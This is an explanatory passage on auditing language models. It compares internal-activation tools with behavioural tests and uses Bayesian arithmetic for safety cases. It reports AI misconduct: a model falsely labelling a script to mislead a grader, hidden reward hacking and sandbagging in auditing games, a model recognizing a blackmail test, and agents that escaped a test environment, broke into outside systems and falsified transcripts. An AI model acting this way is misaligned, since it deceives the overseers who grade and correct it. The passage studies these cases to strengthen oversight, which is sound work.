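A model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its output, so some developers also examine the model's activations before releasing it. A white-box audit uses a model's internal activations or weights as well as its outputs, while a black-box audit uses only inputs and outputs. Anthropic has used white-box methods in audits of its Claude models. Researchers have also tested how well such methods find deliberately planted faults.

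### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

An activation in a large language model is a list of thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property from this list. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, wants to run these probes while agents work.

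Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) during tests and (1, 1) in real use. A probe for detecting tests could ignore the second number and give a positive result whenever the first is above 2.

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a long list. It learns the list as it is trained to reproduce the original activations, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. A researcher or another language model then reads the texts in which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "government regulation." The label is a judgment, and the list may have no feature for what an auditor most needs to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that only trained researchers can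 interpret the output of such tools.

Steering changes an activation while the model is running and observes what happens to the output:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is a direction, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move along it. Researchers often get $v$ by subtracting the average activation for one kind of text from the average for another. In the two-number example, the difference between tests and real use is (2, 0). With $\alpha = -1$, steering turns a test activation of (3, 1) into (1, 1), and the model continues as if the test were real use, to the extent that its output depends on these two numbers.

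Steering is an intervention that changes a model's internal activations along a chosen direction, much like editing a pedestrian out of a camera image. If the output changes, the direction can affect the model's behavior. Heat maps, probes and sparse autoencoders display information about the model without changing its output, so probes and sparse autoencoders may pick up information that the model never uses.

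Steering may put a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that steering models toward honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. Researchers can guard against some of these errors by repeating the experiment with a random steering vector of the same length.

### Searching for planted behaviors

In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden fault into a model and other people try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an objective that involved reward hacking and trained it not to reveal this. Three of the four teams that audited the model found the objective.

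This result is not clear evidence for internal tools, because some of the methods in the game did not require access to the model's activations. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it learned to hide when speaking as the assistant. A game by Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gives more reason to look inside the model. Their hidden models deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify them.

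People can play such an auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore had an AI agent audit 56 models they built from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior with either example conversations or documents that described it, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

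The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it also had one tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It audited every model 16 times with each tool. The table gives some of the success rates over all 56 models. The first three black-box tools used another language model to generate varied prompts for the auditor.

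| Tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Other white-box tools did better than honesty steering. When the researchers planted the behavior with documents and used the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they planted it with conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Even in the most favorable case, the white-box tools did worse than the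 best black-box tools.

The auditor often failed to use good evidence. One model was meant to write computer programs but cheated on impossible problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, a strong hint, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The same tool helped a lot with another model, which was biased against AI regulation. Through conversation alone, the auditor found the bias in only one of 16 runs. After seeing features about regulation and criticism of government, it questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed in its answers, and it succeeded in eight runs. Two of the black-box tools led to success in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

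A better auditor might therefore get more out of internal tools, which are also changing quickly. The logit lens, one of the tools in the benchmark, translates activations from a middle layer into words and gave little benefit. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe preliminary results from a newer kind of lens that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. On the other hand, the benchmark may overstate how well internal tools work, because training a model on one narrow behavior can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. The planted behaviors also appeared whenever the right situation came up, so black-box tools might do much worse on a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test.

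For a safety case, how often the audits failed matters more than how the tools ranked. The hardest models had learned the behavior from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 22.2%, so an audit would usually miss the fault, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points. Even a successful run produced ten guesses. In a real audit, the developer would not know which guesses were correct and would have to test each one on the model.

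### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has tried to make activations easier to read by translating them into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Both learn from the error in the reconstruction, which the paper reports as the fraction of variance explained:

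$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description helped no more than knowing the average. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two copies could in principle communicate through a private code, using sentences that mean something different to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the descriptions probably carry most of their information in the ordinary meaning of the words.

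The descriptions still contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the system named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighboring words. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was "thinking," which are the ones an auditor cares about. Like other explanation artifacts, a description may therefore be convincing but wrong.

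Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one automated test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's different result, although its instructions required it to report results accurately. Internal evidence helped explain this fault, which the behavioral test had already found. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and used that, and a separate method for tracing the influence of features supported this explanation. References to deception appeared only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

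In another case, the descriptions led researchers to the cause of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model started to write in it, as though the model had classified the user as a foreigner. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Black-box tests could count the language switches but would not have pointed so directly to the data.

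The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying example. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the descriptions of its internal activity referred to a grader and included the idea of using the line to mislead it. Anyone who read the script could have found the macro and the false label. The internal evidence added a likely motive, which matters because a model that tries to fool graders may do so in other tasks.

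Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar motive in Opus 4.6 by altering its activations. They asked the model for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number when the formula was absent, but almost always gave an even one when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a text description of an activation near the formula. They reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and steered the model along the difference between the two. This produced odd answers much more often than steering in a random direction did, and the model still always answered with a number.

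This is good evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the answer. The researchers' rhyme experiment, in which they changed a planned "rabbit" to "mouse", is weaker evidence. The steering worked only about half the time, and the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, whereas the edited text about rewards didn't mention odd numbers as the new goal. But the odd-number task is a toy problem, and the researchers note that the model's behavior on it is brittle. The steering effect also had to show up in the model's answers, so the final evidence was a count of those answers.

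### Finding and suppressing evaluation awareness

Tools that look inside a model are especially useful for checking whether its good behavior in tests depends on it recognizing that it is being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The model scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, but it had recognized that they were tests.

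Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test but didn't write that it did. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one description of its activations read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

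To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random words from the model's side of each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if the description of any of them referred to a test. This rule can easily give false alarms, because a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. In practice, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Two researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

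Because nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was in a test, the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's evaluation awareness, and rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic. The measured awareness changed as expected each time, even in transcripts where the model wrote almost nothing about being in a test. So the method seems to detect unspoken awareness, though a model can recognize the format of a test without acting differently.

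A developer can check whether a model acts differently when it recognizes a test by suppressing that awareness and rerunning the behavioral tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 test runs. The developer steers it away from the activations associated with tests and repeats the runs, and now it misbehaves in 80. When the developer instead steers it in random directions of the same length, it misbehaves in two. The original results would then be a poor guide to real use, because the good behavior seems to have depended on recognizing the test. In the experiments that Hobbhahn described, removing evaluation awareness also made covert harmful behavior more frequent.

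The 8% would not be the failure rate in real use either. Steering may have affected more than the model's awareness of being tested, as it did for the models that confessed to faults they didn't have. If misbehavior had stayed at zero, the developer would have some reassurance but would still need to show that the steering had worked, since the model might represent the test in ways the chosen direction doesn't capture. Rewriting the scenarios to be more realistic is a useful second check because it doesn't intervene on the model's activations. If both methods reveal more misbehavior, damage from steering is a less likely explanation.

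### How far auditors can rely on internal tools

The usual argument for looking inside a model is that a deceptive one could learn to say whatever its testers want to hear, but faking its activations would be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability research is urgent, and many researchers hoped it would lead to highly reliable safeguards. Orgad, Barez and colleagues go further in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), arguing that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve.

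Behavioral tests and internal tools can both miss a dangerous model. No finite set of tests can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers in all of them. Similarly, an auditor who looks inside a model and finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and there is no accepted way to tell how much of a model one has to understand before finding no sign is good evidence that there is no deception. If a description recovers 60% to 80% of the variance, the deception could be in the remainder. Compact proofs avoid this problem by allowing for the worst case in everything the explanation omits, but so far they work only for tiny networks.

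Some who favor white-box tools reply that black-box methods do well in auditing games partly because researchers haven't tried hard to make the models in those games look harmless. Companies train commercial models heavily to give acceptable answers, so the activations of those models may reveal more than their outputs. This argument is plausible, but the *AuditBench* results give it only limited support, because stronger training against confession made the models harder to audit with white-box tools as well.

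Practical results have led several researchers to set less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, and in December 2025 it announced a change of direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific problems, with experiments to measure progress. Orgad and colleagues likewise want researchers to judge an explanation by the decisions it makes possible and to compare it with simpler methods. They cite a benchmark in which prompting and further training often controlled a model's behavior better than steering did. They also point out that most internal methods require access to the weights, which companies often keep private. Without the weights, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own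 audit or negotiate access.

Anthropic has made a similar change, but because the need has become more pressing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey expects developers to need tools that inspect activations directly as traces become less informative.

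An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why this matters, but also why reasoning traces are still worth reading. Agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts, and METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The published reports mention no examination of the main model's activations, and the investigators could not run the model. Yet OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

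An internal audit is easier to use when it finds something than when it finds nothing. If the audit's descriptions of the model's internals refer to a grader, the developer can remove every hint of a grader from the task, run it a few hundred times, and count how often the model still cheats. Nobody would have thought to run this test without the audit, and the count shows how much the finding matters. When an audit finds nothing, the developer has no such test to run and can only report how often the same auditors, with the same tools, found faults planted on purpose in similar models.

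## Calculating what explanations and tests support together

A developer who knows how often auditors find planted faults can use Bayes' rule to combine an internal audit with a test record. Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability in response to evidence.

### A two-hypothesis example

Suppose the braking model either is free of a certain fault or has it and fails in a fraction $q$ of pedestrian encounters. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The regulator starts with a prior, $\pi$, which is her probability that the model is fault-free before she sees any tests. The model then passes $n$ independent tests. A fault-free model always does this, and a faulty one does it with probability $(1-q)^n$, so the probability that the model is fault-free becomes

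$$P(\text{fault-free} \mid n \text{ passes}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-q)^n}$$

The table shows the result of 2,000 clean tests for two failure rates and two priors. The prior of 0.9 represents the belief of a regulator who started at 0.5 and then saw good evidence from the model's internals.

| Failure rate if faulty | Prior | After 2,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
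| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.985 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a faulty model has only a 13.5% chance of passing all 2,000 tests, so the tests provide much of the regulator's confidence. At 1 in 100,000, it passes them all 98% of the time, and nearly all of her confidence comes from her prior. Internal evidence could therefore help most with rare faults, which tests are unlikely to reveal. A mistaken prior also does the most harm when faults are rare, because clean test results would not expose the mistake.

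### What an explanation is worth

Bayes' rule is simpler in odds, which are a probability divided by its complement. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1, and 0.9 is odds of 9. The regulator multiplies her starting odds by one factor for the explanation and another for the tests:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{fault-free})}{P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{faulty})} \times \frac{1}{(1-q)^n}$$

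The fraction in the middle is the explanation's likelihood ratio, or how many times more often such an explanation appears for sound models than for faulty ones. A ratio of 9 is needed to raise the probability that the model is sound from a prior of 0.5 to 0.9. The explanation would have that ratio if, for instance, it appeared for 90% of sound models and 10% of faulty ones.

A heat map that looks equally good for both kinds of model has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, however convincing it looks. Showing the regulator 50 such maps doesn't help, because their combined ratio is still 1. Guided backpropagation is likely to have a ratio close to 1 for many faults, since its maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights.

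An explanation with likelihood ratio $L$ has the same effect as about $\ln(L)/q$ clean tests, where $q$ is the fraction of encounters in which the fault causes a failure. A ratio of 9 has the effect of about 2,200 tests for a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 encounters, and about 220,000 for one that causes one in 100,000. A company that claimed 220,000 clean tests would have to show the logs, and a claim about an explanation's ratio deserves the same scrutiny.

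To measure the ratio, a developer needs models with known faults, such as those that researchers build for auditing games. Reviewers judge explanations of sound and faulty models without knowing which is which, and the developer counts how often each kind passes. If all of 20 sound models passed and none of 20 faulty ones did, the true pass rate for faulty models could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so the developer could justify a ratio of at most about 7. To justify a ratio of 100, reviewers would have to judge about 300 faulty models without passing any. Even then, the ratio would apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones.

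In *AuditBench*, auditors identified the planted behavior in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models. If a similar audit raises a false alarm for 2% of sound models, it is about 1.26 times as likely to find nothing in a sound model as in a faulty one (0.98/0.778). Finding nothing therefore raises the probability that the model is sound from 0.5 to only 0.56. A reported fault is about 11 times as likely for a faulty model and lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.08, so it can be a good reason to stop a release even though a clean result from the same audit offers little reassurance.

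The company's choice of what to show also affects the ratio. If a faulty model produces a good heat map in 30% of encounters, a good map from a random encounter is some evidence that the model is sound. But if the company makes ten maps and shows only the best, 97% of faulty models will produce at least one good map, and the ratio falls to nearly 1.

### How prior confidence changes the miles required

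The two-hypothesis example assumes that a faulty model fails at a known rate. A real regulator doesn't know the rate and would have to assign a probability to every possible rate to do a full calculation. In practice, people choose a mathematically convenient distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the answer when the record contains few or no failures.

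In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to state only what she can defend. For a vehicle, this might be a confidence $\theta$ that the rate of fatal events per mile is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the claim that the rate is at most $p$, a less strict limit than $\epsilon$.

When the car has driven $n$ miles without a death, the least favorable prior has only two points. It puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and all the rest just above $p$. A car far worse than $p$ would probably have had a fatal crash by now, so the hardest bad car to rule out is one that only just misses the claim. The calculation then looks much like the two-hypothesis example:

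$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the claim that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do, with a goal 100 times stricter than that claim. The table gives the miles needed for 95% confidence. The middle row follows from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
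|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, which they calculated without a prior, is close to the one in the middle row. A company that began with 95% confidence that it had met the goal would need no miles, so the regulator has to examine where the prior comes from as closely as the driving record.

The 90% figure in the paper is for simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods and that bring the car to a safe stop without machine learning. Zhao and colleagues would base this initial figure on the fraction of similar systems, with similar verification, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. It does not come from explanations of a neural network, and an explanation method would need a comparable track record before anyone could base a prior on it.

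Prior confidence can also reduce the testing needed for less demanding claims, which are already practical to test. An earlier paper, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), considers vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. With 90% prior confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 clean miles support a claim of 1 in 1,000. For the braking claim of 1 in 10,000 encounters, the formula that includes prior confidence requires about 8,300 clean encounters if the regulator is 90% confident in a rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 57,000 if she is only 10% confident. The formula for clean records alone requires 30,000.

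No number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has not said how likely rates below the goal are. Failures also greatly increase the miles needed under this method. In one example with a 90% prior and a single death on record, the car needs 3.9 billion miles to support the claim, compared with 1.15 billion under a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. Once there is a death on record, the good car is almost perfect under the least favorable prior, so even one death is strong evidence that this car is not the good one.

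Zhao and colleagues also calculate how many more miles a car needs after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim with a 90% prior. If the regulator is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the 69 million for a car assessed from scratch because she would start that assessment with a 90% prior, but for the updated car she has only 80% confidence that it is no worse than the old one.

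An explanation of what an update changed could therefore save about 150 million miles if it justified raising the regulator's confidence from 80% to 99%. Explanations are better suited to this than to establishing a failure rate, since engineers often know what they changed. But they can be wrong about what the change does, as Waymo was with the school buses.

High confidence that a failure rate is below some limit also doesn't guarantee a low overall chance of failure. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) consider an expert who is 99% sure that the rate is below the limit but can't say how high it might be otherwise. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as about 1%, a hundred times the limit, because a system that exceeds the limit might fail every time. A few tests without failures would rule out a system that always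 fails, but the remaining doubt may still add more to the overall chance of failure than the claimed rate does.

Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge the failure rate of a safety function after a presentation and several rounds of questions and discussion. Three judged the rate to be very high. The rest were about 90% confident that the function failed in fewer than 1 in 100 demands, but their judgments implied an average rate right at that limit. Experts with the same information can arrive at very different priors, so a regulator should repeat the calculation with several of these priors.

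### Operating conditions that differ in risk

These calculations count every mile the same, whether the car drove it on an empty freeway or a crowded street at night. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) argues that this can make an assessment too optimistic, and proposes tracking each operating condition separately, along with its share of the driving.

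In an invented example, Popov divides driving into five conditions. The worst makes up 10% of driving and has an expected 6.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. A fleet then drives 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition. If the assessor pools the miles, her confidence that the overall rate is at most 2 accidents per 1,000 miles rises from 41% to 56%. If she tracks the conditions separately, her confidence falls to 36%.

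Confidence falls because Popov's method also treats the 500 miles as evidence about where the cars will drive in future. The clean miles lower the expected rate in the worst condition from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000, but that condition's expected share of the driving rises from 10% to 23%, so the expected overall rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles. This is sensible if the 500 miles are a fair sample of how customers will use the cars. If the company instead sought out difficult roads and the share in use stays at 10%, the expected overall rate falls to about 1.95.

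Popov also concludes that conservative Bayesian inference is not reliably conservative, because it gives a confidence of 54% here, but that figure is a mistake. The calculation uses the 41% prior confidence in a rate of 2 per 1,000 as if it were confidence in the stricter rate of 1 per 1,000. The example's prior confidence in the stricter rate is 2.8%, for which the formula gives about 5%, far below Popov's own 36%. A second criticism is stronger. After two accidents in the 500 miles, the conservative method's confidence drops below 1 in 10,000, while tracking the conditions separately still gives 34%. Real fleets have accidents, so a method this sensitive to them may be of little use to a regulator.

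Pooling the miles assumes that a clean mile in one condition is equally good evidence about all the others, while Popov's method assumes that it is no evidence about them. Popov acknowledges that this may be hard to justify, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. For most models, the right weight is probably somewhere in between, and an explanation could help estimate it. If engineers showed that a model detects pedestrians in the same way by day and by night, the regulator could count its daytime record as some evidence of its safety at night. A few hundred night tests would be a good check on that argument.

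### Tests that all give the same answer

The calculations so far treat the tests as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor to doubt that assumption. In its model, one failure can make another more likely, so failures can cluster. In the extreme case, all the tests give the same result, so a system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

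If the assessor allows for this possibility, a long clean record can eventually lower her confidence. Suppose she starts with three possibilities:

- a good system that fails in 1 of 100,000 demands, with a probability of 75%
- a bad system that fails slightly more often than 1 in 10,000, with independent tests, at 20%
- the same bad system with tests that all give the same result, at 5%

After 30,000 clean tests, her confidence in the good system has risen from 75% to 90%. It then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 43% after 300,000, because even the good system should have failed about three times in 300,000 tests. Tests that cannot reveal a failure would always come back clean, so they become a better explanation as the clean results accumulate.

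Salako and Zhao suggest two ways this could happen in practice. The tests may be easier than real use, or the program that checks the answers may miss failures. A driving simulator with no night scenes would be easier than real driving, and a language model that grades an agent's transcripts too leniently would miss failures.

A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the reliability claim they support. In one case, after 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who was certain that the tests were independent could be 99% confident that the failure rate was below about 1 in 21,000. If she instead assigned a 0.35% prior probability to the results being positively correlated, she could be 99% confident only that the rate was below 1 in 10.

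The outcome is less severe if the system may be free of faults, as in the two-hypothesis example. A fault-free system can pass any number of tests, so confidence never falls, but it levels off below certainty. Suppose the regulator's original 50% doubt includes 5 percentage points for the possibility that the model has a fault the tests can't reveal. Her confidence after 2,000 clean tests is then 0.82 instead of 0.88, and it will never exceed 0.91.

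Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can leave an assessor more confident in the long run than no failures would, because they show that the tests can detect a failure. A developer can get the same reassurance more easily by running the tests on models with planted faults. If the faulty models pass too, the tests have a likelihood ratio of 1 for those faults, like an uninformative heat map.

### Arguments with two legs

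Engineers sometimes support one safety claim with two separate arguments, called legs, in case one is unsound. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) cites the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, whose safety case used two legs for its protection software. The paper then calculates how much a second leg helps.

Each leg of the argument consists of some evidence and the assumptions behind it. For example, 4,603 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, provided that the test demands are independent and resemble real ones. If the assessor is only 99% sure of this assumption, and counts the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, her doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can't bring her doubt below the 1% that comes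 from the assumption.

A second leg of the argument, with different assumptions, can reduce the remaining doubt. Suppose each leg gives 90% confidence if its assumptions are true, and each leg's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false. One leg then gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% confidence. For two legs, Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two valid legs give no more confidence than one, so the confidence is $0.9 \times (1-r)$, where $r$ is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false.

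They also consider combining a testing leg with a proof that the software has no faults. The proof's conclusion is certain if its assumptions are true, so if there is a 10% chance that they are false, the proof alone gives 90% confidence. The table shows both combinations. The lower two figures in the last column come from extending their calculation to dependent legs.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Two testing legs | Testing leg and proof leg |
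|---|---|---|
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% (partly dependent) | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (fully dependent) | 81% | 90% |

With full dependence, the second testing leg adds nothing, and the combination with a proof is no better than the proof alone.

The proof leg is closest to what developers hope to get from looking inside a model, but few explanations qualify, because a leg has to support the claim by itself if its assumptions are true. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues do that for tiny networks. A heat map doesn't support the claim by itself, but it can still contribute to the calculation through its likelihood ratio, if someone has measured it.

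A single test failure refutes a proof that there are no faults. The testing leg then has to support the claim alone, which takes 6,635 clean demands instead of 4,603. A single counterexample would likewise refute an explanation that implies a model can't fail in a certain way.

### A shared blind spot

Suppose the company tests its braking model on 2,000 recorded encounters and has engineers study its internals on the same recordings. The model passes every test, and the internal evidence looks good, with a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the two factors gives the regulator a confidence of 0.985. But all the recordings are from daytime, and the model may have a fault that appears only at night. A model with this fault would pass every test and produce the same internal evidence as a sound one, so both ratios are 1 for this fault.

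Suppose the regulator's original 50% doubt is split equally between a daytime fault and a night fault. The tests and the internal evidence nearly rule out the daytime fault but provide no evidence against the night fault, so her confidence is about 0.66. More daytime tests or better explanations of daytime scenes could never raise it above two thirds.

The two legs can share more than data. If the same language model grades the tests and labels the explanations, its mistakes affect both. Evaluation awareness can also distort both an agent's behavior and its reasoning trace. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) describes the same problem in ordinary software. Engineers may verify a program against a written specification and also use that specification to decide which test results are correct. An error in the specification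 can then invalidate both legs.

Littlewood and Wright modeled such an argument in detail. In one plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third of what it had been. In other cases, a second leg that fully supported the claim lowered confidence in it. To see how, suppose that after the first leg an assessor is 90% sure that a system is sound, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that the system is faulty and its checker is broken and approves everything. If sound systems pass the second check only 80% of the time, a pass is more likely with the broken checker, so her confidence falls to about 88%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts and systems.

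A company can choose the two legs of its argument so that they have different weaknesses. It might have one team test the model on one set of recordings and another team study its internals on recordings from different cities and hours. This should help, but Bloomfield and Littlewood caution against expecting too much from it. They cite a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light. Independent groups checked one another's work for more than a century, yet physicists collectively still overestimated the accuracy of their measurements.

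Bloomfield and Littlewood also admit that these doubts are hugely difficult to quantify. More recently, Bloomfield and Rushby's *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* proposes a method that calculates confidence differently depending on how independent the parts of an argument are. For AI models, developers can measure some of the dependence directly by applying both the tests and the explanation method to the same set of faulty models. If each misses 10% of the faulty models and the misses are independent, only 1% get past both. Assuming that sound models always pass, passing both would then raise the probability that a model is sound from a prior of 0.5 to 0.99. If 8% get past both, the probability rises only to 0.93, barely above the 0.91 that either check would give alone.

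## How safety cases and deployment rules use the two kinds of evidence

Published safety cases for AI rarely contain calculations like these, but they show which claims developers support with tests and which they support with explanations or evidence from a model's internals. Developers use tests to support nearly all their claims about behavior.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument as outsiders in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind claims that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that Gemini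 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The company bases the first claim on earlier literature and threat modeling, and the second on behavioral tests.

According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges. The company concluded that the model had reached none of the capability levels the company considers critical, and was therefore "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm." Even if the five stealth challenges were a random sample of the ways a model might have to hide its actions, the 95% confidence interval for the share Gemini 2.5 Pro could manage would be wide, from 5% to 85%. The challenges were not a random sample, so the conclusion depends mostly on how well they represent real work inside the company.

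The reviewers doubted that the test tasks represent deployment well. They found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show expert stealth on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They concluded the same about situational awareness. They published no likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been too subjective and the test results overlapped. A model that deliberately underperforms (called sandbagging) gets the same scores as one that lacks the ability, and Google DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best.

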